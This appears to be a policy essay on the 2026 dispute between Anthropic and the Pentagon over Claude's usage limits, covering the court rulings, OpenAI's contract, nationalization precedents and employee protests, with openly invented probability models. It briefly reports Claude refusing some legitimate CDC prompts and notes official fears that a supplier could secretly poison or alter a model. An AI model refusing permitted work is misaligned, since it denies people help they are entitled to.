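The government could probably have got most of what it wanted without retraining Claude, because on the Pentagon's systems the two limits existed only as contract terms. Claude might still have refused some requests because of its training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, found that Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

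The threat also undermined the designation, because invoking the act would have required Hegseth to treat Claude as essential to national security. Days later, he declared it a danger to national security. Lin cited the contradiction as evidence that the government did not believe its own account of the risk.

The Defense Production Act matters to foreign customers even though Hegseth did not use it. A rated order for computing capacity could push a European hospital's work behind the Pentagon's without anyone breaking a promise about safety or privacy. The act also shields a company from damages for anything it does, or fails to do, in order to comply. A contract with heavy damages for breach is normally a costly signal, but under a rated order the American company would have a defense against paying them, at least in American courts. Foreign courts might not accept that defense.

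### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws. Challenges under one of them can only go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed both there and in San Francisco on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
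| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts that count | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | The same, plus extracting data, with "manipulate" in place of "subvert" |
| Reach | The military's national security systems | Potentially contracts across the whole government |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
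| Result | Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 | The court ruled for the government on September 25 |

An analysis on the legal site Lawfare found only one earlier use of either law on the public record. That use, in September 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss software company with reported Russian ties, which is closer than Anthropic to the kind of supplier Congress had in mind.

Lin provisionally blocked the measures on March 26 and issued a full ruling in August. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic submitted evidence that a model does not change after it is handed over, and that the company cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new version before they use it. The government did not rebut this evidence and instead cited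 the fear that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

Lin observed that many software suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts by adversaries, not open disagreement over a contract. Her order also lists procedural failures. The law requires the secretary to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but the one in the file came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

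She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing. Her ruling covered the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded the powers of his office, and left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit had signaled a different view in April by declining to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges weighed "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court control over military AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI models "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

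Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Rao joined. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, goes through the reasoning in detail. Anthropic had argued that the 2018 law targets hostile states and other bad actors. The majority found no requirement of bad intent and focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant it. Under those definitions, a supplier whose contract withholds a function from the military can be a supply chain risk even if it does so openly.

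Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She applied the same rules of interpretation, along with the law's legislative history, and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a certain risk. Clearinghouse's summary reverses her position by stating that Anthropic did fall within the definition, apparently because a "not" is missing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant to address.

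The wording of the two laws explains part of the split. One covers "an adversary" who may "subvert" a system, which is hard to stretch to a company that openly declines a contract term, while the other covers "any person" who may "manipulate" one, which is easier. A week after Lin's ruling, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin also had more to consider, including the president's post and the order to contractors.

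The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive, since he made both determinations on March 3. Lin found that he was punishing speech. The majority found that he was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, as summarized in the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He probably had both motives. The Pentagon had pressed for the new terms for months before the dispute became public, so the refusal mattered by itself. But a supplier that declined quietly would probably have lost a contract, and the president would not have denounced it publicly.

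Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20. Unless it steps in, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider measures.

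### The government's case

Hegseth's broadest order was indefensible, and his lawyers hardly tried to defend it, but the concern behind the demand deserves more respect. An army that builds its planning or logistics around a model needs to know that the model will work when commanders need it, including in situations that the contract's drafters didn't foresee. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

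The record contains some support for this worry. Michael declared that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be unworkable, since an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a call to be answered. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ultimatum expired that the company had no objection to that use, and the record shows no attempt to stop it. Even the Lawfare analysis, which argued that the designation was unlawful, granted that Claude raised some real concerns about the reliability of its supplier.

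The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump and the only group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues on democratic grounds that accountable officials, not profit-seeking companies, should decide the terms of war. If Anthropic's next chief executive opposed arming Ukraine or Taiwan, many people who admire Amodei's two limits would not want that view written into the Pentagon's software.

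This argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does little to justify the designation, because Anthropic had offered to leave and help with the handover. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Claude inside other contractors' products. That was a practical problem, but Michael did not mention it in his memo, and Lin pointed out that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has excluded.

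The government's later conduct also makes it hard to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur. In April 2026 senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The government wanted the company's technology on its own terms, a motive that is more ordinary than fear of sabotage but more worrying for foreign customers.

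### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract lets the department use the company's models for all lawful purposes, which was the wording Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI said it had its own limits against using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

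OpenAI's contract expresses these limits largely through existing law. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and other authorities. OpenAI said the contract refers to these rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. After criticism from users and staff, the company added a clause in early March that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

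Anthropic had objected that existing law allows too much, and OpenAI's original terms did not address that objection. If an agency may lawfully buy Americans' location records in bulk, a duty to obey the law doesn't stop it from asking a model to analyze them. The March clause goes further, though much depends on how the Pentagon interprets "intentional". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater".

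OpenAI also relied on technical control, saying it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters in place and have cleared employees involved. If the filters work as described, they may be worth more than Anthropic's contract terms because they can block a request, which a contract cannot do. But no outsider can inspect them on a classified network. Michael had complained that Anthropic might change a model's behavior during an operation, which he called an unacceptable risk from a supplier, yet the Pentagon then signed with a supplier that runs its own filters on the model.

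### How a foreign government might read the dispute

The refusal should considerably raise a ministry's estimate of W, the chance that a company wants to keep its pledge. Suppose a ministry had put the chance that Anthropic meant what it said about the two limits at 50 percent, and suppose a sincere company would defy such an ultimatum 60 percent of the time and an insincere one 10 percent. After the refusal, the odds that Anthropic was sincere would be six to one, or about 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a refusal under threat is better evidence of sincerity than press releases.

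Anthropic could expect heavy losses from defying the Pentagon, even if its actual losses turned out smaller. Amodei could not have known in February that a judge would step in within a month, although he may have hoped for it. A skeptic could object that the company also gained from its defiance. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity, and the government's lawyers pointed to reports of the company's rapid revenue growth in the spring. Lin gave those reports little weight because they described the months after she had blocked the measures. The evidence covers only these two limits, however, and the company might not keep its promises about customer data or pre-release testing under equal pressure.

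The dispute is even more informative about D, the chance that the home state demands a breach. For limits on lawful military use, D was close to 1, since Hegseth's January order covered every AI supplier and his department was willing to damage one of the country's leading AI companies to enforce it. Washington may be less likely to demand a German ministry's files, but the dispute shows that the administration does not treat a company's pledge as an obstacle once officials think national security is involved. The same officials would decide whether a foreign customer's interests conflict with national security.

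Anthropic could hold out because the Pentagon was asking it to sign a contract, which Americans are free to decline even if the government then penalizes them for it. Anthropic had no such choice about the June export directive, which it obeyed, because violating export controls is a crime. A rated order under the Defense Production Act would have made refusing the February demand a crime too. Foreign officials estimating R, the chance that a company holds out, should therefore consider the legal form a demand is likely to take before they consider the company's courage.

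Anthropic's refusal also did not change what the American military can do. Hegseth had said he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI proved him right within hours. Anthropic kept its pledge in the sense that it never agreed to the two uses, but a foreign government worried about autonomous weapons had at least as much reason to worry in March as in January. Binding the state would take a law or a joint refusal by suppliers, not one company's refusal.

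Anthropic's limits offered foreigners little protection. The company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, but its policy expressly allowed foreign intelligence analysis. If the NSA had intercepted a French minister's messages and used Claude to summarize them, Anthropic would not have broken any promise. The legal authorities in OpenAI's contract include those that the EU's top court found inadequate in Schrems II. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare could have protected foreigners, who are the most likely targets of American weapons. But the company based it mainly on Claude's unreliability, so the case for it weakens as the models improve.

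Even Americans had only Anthropic's contract to protect them. The company could not technically enforce its limits on the Pentagon's systems or directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read them. This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, because a supplier can't sabotage systems it can't access. It also meant that the Pentagon could have broken the limits without Anthropic finding out, unless an employee or a journalist revealed it.

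The formula in the first section leaves out this kind of failure, because it assumes that a state must demand something before a company's pledge can fail. Let S be the chance that the state quietly ignores the limit:

Chance that the limit holds = W × (1 − D × (1 − R)) × (1 − S)

With W at 0.95, D at 0.4 and R at 0.6, the chance is 0.80 if S is zero and 0.64 if S is 0.2. Courage at Anthropic would not change S. S matters less to a foreign ministry that buys Claude for its own use, since the ministry can at least watch its own systems. It matters most when the ministry is relying on a promise about what the American government does with the product.

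The courts are the most reassuring part of the dispute for foreign governments, but the protection they offer is uneven. Anthropic sued within a week and won an injunction within a month, whereas no Chinese company is known to have publicly fought China's security services in court. Lin noted, however, that the usual targets of these designations are foreign actors without due process rights, so a European supplier with no American presence could not expect the same treatment. The D.C. Circuit then held that restrictive terms can make a supplier a risk regardless of its motives.

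According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning, and employees of rival laboratories filed their own briefs. Most companies have a weaker product than Claude and less money for lawyers, so their R was probably lower than Anthropic's even before the dispute. If the full D.C. Circuit leaves the ruling in place, a ministry should lower its estimate of R for all of them, including those that have never quarreled with Washington.

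## Truman's steel seizure and the prospect of nationalizing an AI company

Throughout its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic kept its owners and managers, who could refuse, sue and appeal. A home state can also take over a company, whose new managers then answer to the state and decide which of the company's old promises to keep. The leading American test of a takeover in the name of defense dates from the Korean War, when President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills.

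### The seizure of 1952

The steelworkers' contracts ran out at the end of 1951. A federal wage board proposed new terms, but the companies and the union still could not agree, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea, because almost every weapon needs steel. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

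A district judge ruled against the government on April 30, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the same day. The government still held the mills when the Supreme Court decided the case on June 2, eight weeks after the seizure. Truman's order had let Sawyer set the workers' terms of employment, but the justices barred him from changing them until the Court ruled.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labor disputes. The government conceded that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed some seizures. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production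 Act (DPA), "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Black also held that commanding the armed forces does not entitle a president to take private property to keep production going. The dissenters thought the emergency justified Truman's action. After the ruling, the union struck for more than seven weeks.

Of the justices in the majority, only Black and William O. Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, in which he sorted presidential acts by what Congress has said about them.

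| What Congress has done | The president's power | What this could mean for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the act | At its greatest | A seizure that follows a statute step by step |
| Neither authorized nor ruled out the act | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | An emergency order on a matter no statute covers |
| Ruled it out, openly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | A seizure that bypasses the procedures Congress laid down |

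Jackson put the steel seizure in his lowest category of presidential power because Congress had provided three other procedures and Truman had used none of them. He also denied that a president may seize properties without legal support "because they are important or even essential" to the military. Military need is the argument a president would most likely make for seizing an AI company.

Jackson's opinion is less reassuring for a defense contractor. The government had cited President Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of a California aircraft plant as a precedent. Jackson answered that the plant was under binding contracts to supply the government, whereas no one claimed that the steel companies were. An AI company with a Pentagon contract is more like the aircraft plant than the steel companies.

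### What a president could use today

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities urgently needed for defense, in return for compensation, until Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Baker (2021), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, notes in the brief *A DPA for the 21st Century* that four of the act's original seven titles are gone. The remaining three let the president put defense orders first, allocate materials, services and facilities, offer loans and purchase guarantees, and survey industry.

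The allocation power comes closest to a seizure. Baker suggests that the government could use the act in a crisis to give itself priority on cloud computing. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met. If the government allocated computing power this way, an AI company could keep its name and staff but have too few chips to fulfill its promises.

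One of the procedures that Truman ignored is still law. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order goods for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. Another statute gives a similar power in wartime or when war is imminent. Congress wrote both laws for factories, and a court would have to decide whether a model's weights count as "articles or materials". Military departments can also condemn land, which would let them take a data center but not the model running in it.

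A president who wanted to seize a whole AI company would therefore probably need authorization from Congress, or would have to act where Jackson thought presidential power weakest. Government lawyers could reply that letting a power lapse is different from forbidding it, which would put the seizure in Jackson's middle category, where the president's power is uncertain. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1981, when it upheld a president's settlement of claims against Iran partly because Congress had long tolerated such settlements.

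Youngstown restrains only the president. Black wrote that Congress can authorize the taking of private property for public use, and the Constitution then requires only that the government pay for it. The price would be a considerable obstacle. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at $850 billion, so buying half of it would cost $425 billion.

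### Ownership, shares and gradual control

Under full ownership, the state appoints the managers and can rewrite every policy. Foreign governments would at least know that it had happened.

When a government owns part of a company, the size of its stake matters less than the rights attached to it. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier, it had let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, one of the companies that defeated Truman's seizure, on the condition that the government receive a single "golden share". That share lets the president veto plant closures or a move of the headquarters.

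Gradual control, often called soft nationalization, leaves the owners in place while contracts, security clearances and licensing shift decisions to officials. A Cairo Review article predicts that the United States will move in stages, starting with required reporting, then setting conditions on who may use a model, and finally turning to classified development and government-directed computing capacity. A formal takeover would come only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. The process could speed up if a model showed alarming abilities, officials learned of a training run too late, the military came to depend on the technology, or China made a breakthrough.

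President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report safety tests and large computing clusters. An order by President Trump in June 2026 rejected licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day period in which agencies can examine a model before release. Days later, the Commerce Department required a license for exports of Fable 5. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway". That seems right if the term covers authority over releases, but too strong if it implies control of the companies.

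Soft nationalization is harder for a foreign ministry to deal with than a seizure, because it has no obvious date. The company's managers may sincerely go on making the same promises while they control fewer of the relevant decisions. The Cairo Review adds that each increase in Washington's leverage makes freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, more attractive abroad.

### What a government could take

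*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* gives the fullest account of what a government would gain by seizing an AI company. jhallard, a former employee of a leading AI laboratory, wrote it after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic. A government could take chips, power equipment and data centers, and might need only weeks to repurpose an existing data center. But AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud providers, so seizing a laboratory might give the government leases rather than machines. The government could also take model weights, training data and the code that produces new models, and copy them far faster than it could build a steel mill.

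A state that seized an AI company could not take what the staff know but have never written down. Researchers can resign, and California does not enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor. Truman needed the steelworkers too, but the steel they made in June was as good as the steel they had made in April. A coerced laboratory would slow down, jhallard predicts, as senior people left, investors withdrew and customers switched. Since an AI model loses its lead within months, the state would end up owning an outdated one.

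This argument depends on a handful of people being irreplaceable, and jhallard concedes that the laboratories are trying to automate their own research. A company run by fifteen executives, with its research largely automated, would resemble an ordinary defense contractor, whose managers Washington knows how to handle. As an AI company's models improve, the deterrent against a government takeover may therefore weaken while the government gains more reason to want control of the company.

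Even a failed nationalization could do lasting harm to foreign customers. The government would acquire the records of their past use along with the computers, no matter how many researchers resigned in protest.

### The debate from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read essay that the US government would run its own project to build superintelligence before the end of the decade. That November a commission advising Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that in March 2026, after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman mused that it "might be better if building AGI", or AI that matches people at most tasks, "were a government project". Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the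 defense software company Palantir, said that June that he had been warning other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized".

By then officials were discussing government shares in AI companies rather than seizure. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported preliminary discussions with the companies and said that Altman had raised the idea with the administration periodically since Trump's second term began. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasted Trump's voluntary stakes with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50 percent tax on the top AI companies, payable in stock, to create a public wealth fund. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI* (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he supported the principle but not the percentage. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give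 the US government a stake* (2026), citing the Financial Times, said that in July Altman was suggesting a 5 percent stake in each leading company.

Some advocates want the government to nationalize AI companies, not just take a share of their profits. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) argues that both companies promised to serve humanity and then gave in to market incentives. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Senator Sanders's plan for government equity a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues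 in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that calls for public control accompany every major technology.

The buyer's motive matters to foreign customers. A fund that wants dividends has little reason to change a company's privacy policy, and it might want foreign customers to stay. But owning half of the voting shares would give the buyer control of the company's policies, whatever the original purpose, and a later administration could use that control differently.

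Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies in a TIME interview published on October 1 (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Asked about government stakes like the one in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company. As far as the public record shows, the government had taken no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic by early December. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning. Democrats retake Congress in January and want action on AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*), but any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

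### Why distant promises deserve a larger discount

A government takeover can end a pledge that the company has kept. If the US government bought the shares, the company would remain the same legal person and its contracts would still bind it, but the government could rewrite any policy that was not in a contract. If the government took the model weights and computers instead, the company would still be bound by its contracts but could no longer perform them.

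The cumulative risk of a takeover grows with time. If the chance of a takeover in any one year is q, the chance that the company has the same owners after t years is (1 − q)^t. The formula for the chance that a pledge holds has to include this as a factor. The figures below are invented.

| Yearly chance of a takeover | Same owners after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
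| 1% every year | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3% every year | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 1% in the first year, rising by one point a year | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The bottom two rows look the same after five years but very different after ten. Rising risk is the more plausible pattern, since the events The Cairo Review lists become more likely as models grow more capable. On that path, a pledge's chance of holding would fall from 0.80 to about 0.45 over ten years if the new owner dropped every promise, or to about 0.63 if it kept half of them.

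A ministry can therefore give reasonable weight to a company's promise not to train on its files this year, but much less to a promise about how the company will behave once it has built superhuman AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI would have to keep that promise just when a government would be most tempted to take over both projects. Similarly, Trump's assurance to TIME cannot bind whoever takes office in January 2029.

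Defenders of American companies can reply that Youngstown is itself evidence. A president seized an industry in wartime, the owners sued, and the government returned the mills when it lost. No Chinese company can point to a comparable case. This reply is sound but limited. The government obeyed a limit on its power to its own disadvantage, which is better evidence of American conduct than any statement by Altman or Amodei could be. A ministry should consider a sudden seizure by presidential order less likely in the United States than it would without the ruling.

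This protection, however, covers less than a foreign customer needs. It protects the owners, who may prefer to sell, and if a chief executive offers the government shares, there is no seizure for a court to stop. The government could also copy the model's weights before a court ruled. In 1952 the Supreme Court could return the steel mills in much the same condition after eight weeks, but a government that held an AI company for that long could return every file and still keep a copy.

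## Refusal by AI researchers, from Project Maven to the 2026 letters

A government that takes over an AI company can replace its managers in a day, but it still needs researchers who will work for it. So does a government that leaves the owners in place and orders the company to break a pledge. If enough of the staff refused, the company might be unable to break the pledge even if its managers wanted to.

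### Why a state needs willing researchers

Fairly few people have the unwritten knowledge that a state could not seize along with a company, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. American law gives the state much weaker powers over these people than over their employers. The Defense Production Act, for example, exempts contracts of employment. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor, and courts do not order people to keep working for an employer. Congress could draft researchers, as it drafted doctors during the Korean War, but it would have to do so openly. Drafted researchers might not do their best work, and their supervisors would find it hard to tell a halfhearted experiment from one that honestly failed.

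A few refusals change little if the company can hand the work to willing colleagues. Even a broad refusal fails if the state can buy a similar product elsewhere. A refusal also has to be public, or outsiders will mistake it for ordinary delay.

In the formula, staff refusal is a second way for a company to hold out. Let M be the chance that managers resist a demand, and E the chance that employees block a breach their managers have accepted:

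R = M + (1 − M) × E

With the earlier invented values (W at 0.95, D at 0.4 and M at 0.2), staff who have a one in ten chance of blocking the breach raise the pledge's chance of holding only from 0.65 to 0.68. If they have an even chance, it rises to 0.80, the same gain as from halving the chance of a demand. E is therefore worth estimating from past cases.

### The eighteen physicists of 1957

In April 1957 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the country's new army and described them as little more than improved artillery. On April 12 eighteen leading nuclear scientists, including the Nobel laureates Otto Hahn, Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue, replied that one such weapon could destroy a small city. They urged West Germany to give up all nuclear weapons. They also refused to work on producing, testing or using any, according to the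 English text published by the University of Göttingen.

There were only eighteen scientists, but they were among the people a German bomb project would have needed most, and several had worked on Nazi Germany's uranium program. A week later, The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) told British readers that the scientists had hinted they would refuse to help develop a German bomb.

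The refusal was never tested. Adenauer met several of the signatories within days, and his government declared that it had no plans to make nuclear weapons and so no reason to ask for their help. West Germany had promised in a 1954 treaty not to make them. Adenauer wanted American weapons, for which he needed no German physicists. Parliament backed him in March 1958, and the army later trained with rockets whose warheads stayed in American custody.

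A foreign government would have learned something from the declaration about West Germany's ability to build a bomb, since the work would have had to start without the country's most famous physicists. But it would have learned little about the West German government's intentions. In late 1957 the defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, was secretly discussing joint nuclear weapons work with France and Italy, an effort Charles de Gaulle ended in 1958.

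### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon program, begun in 2017, that uses AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google joined it quietly that September through a contractor in Virginia, and the press revealed its role in March 2018. About 4,000 employees then signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). The signers were nearly 5 percent of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They also wanted a published policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to Fortune (2018).

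On June 1 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. The contract was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. A week later Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It cited the principles that October when it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract (Detrick, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, 2018). Google had pursued that contract quietly because it feared another revolt, according to Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018).

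Google's employees had persuaded the company to give up a good deal of money. But the Pentagon had not ordered Google to stay, and it did not punish Google for leaving, beyond some complaints from defense officials that the company was unpatriotic. Maven therefore shows that staff can change what a company wants (W in the formula), but it is much weaker evidence that they can help a company resist a state that insists.

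The refusal worried the Pentagon. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* quotes an internal memo from that June warning that the department could not compete with its adversaries without winning over "key supporters". Chris Lynch, who ran the department's digital service, said the work would go on with "somebody who is far less capable" if necessary. The Pentagon also asked an advisory board to draft ethical principles for military AI and adopted a version of them in 2020. So the protest drew a public commitment from the state itself, although a later defense secretary could rewrite it.

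Google's staff kept the company out of Maven for years, but the project went on using other companies' AI. More than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over Google's part. Amazon and Microsoft picked up the drone analysis, and the software company Palantir became the main contractor. By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to the same explainer. The language model inside it was Anthropic's Claude.

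The pledge Google's employees won lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. It needed no one else's consent, because the pledge was only a policy on its own website.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its two limits, staff at Google and OpenAI tried to solve the problem of replacement. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked both companies to stand together and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. It said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this would work only if "none of us know where the others stand".

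On the evening of February 26, the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the total soon passed 450, with almost 400 from Google, and that about half of the signatories gave their names. By March 10 the total was nearly 900, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). If Google's share of signatures stayed the same, about 0.4 percent of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees had signed, less than a tenth of the proportion that signed the Maven letter. Most of those employees do not build AI models, however, so the share among those who do was certainly higher.

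On March 9 more than 30 employees of the two companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of its Gemini models. The brief probably had some effect. The New York Times reported that Pentagon officials already hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief added to their concern that the company might back out again.

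The fullest inside account comes from Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) explains why he thought a mass walkout would fail. He reasoned that Google would not care about losing a hundred ordinary engineers but might care about losing ten people it could not replace. He feared that even a group of ten would break up once Google offered a few of its members large retention bonuses. A hypothetical example supports his concern. If a plan needs ten people to hold firm, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so, all ten hold firm only about 11 percent of the time. A plan that needs only one person, who has a 20 percent chance of acting, is more likely to succeed.

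Turner's one person was Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act, and Turner wrote 25 pages of model contract terms and oversight rules. Turner says senior managers kept telling him Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo predicting that it would.

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon the day after the letter appeared. At the end of April, as Google's deal approached, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported a new letter from hundreds of the company's AI researchers. More than 600 employees eventually signed it, including over 20 directors and vice presidents who signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google made the deal anyway and never announced it to its staff.

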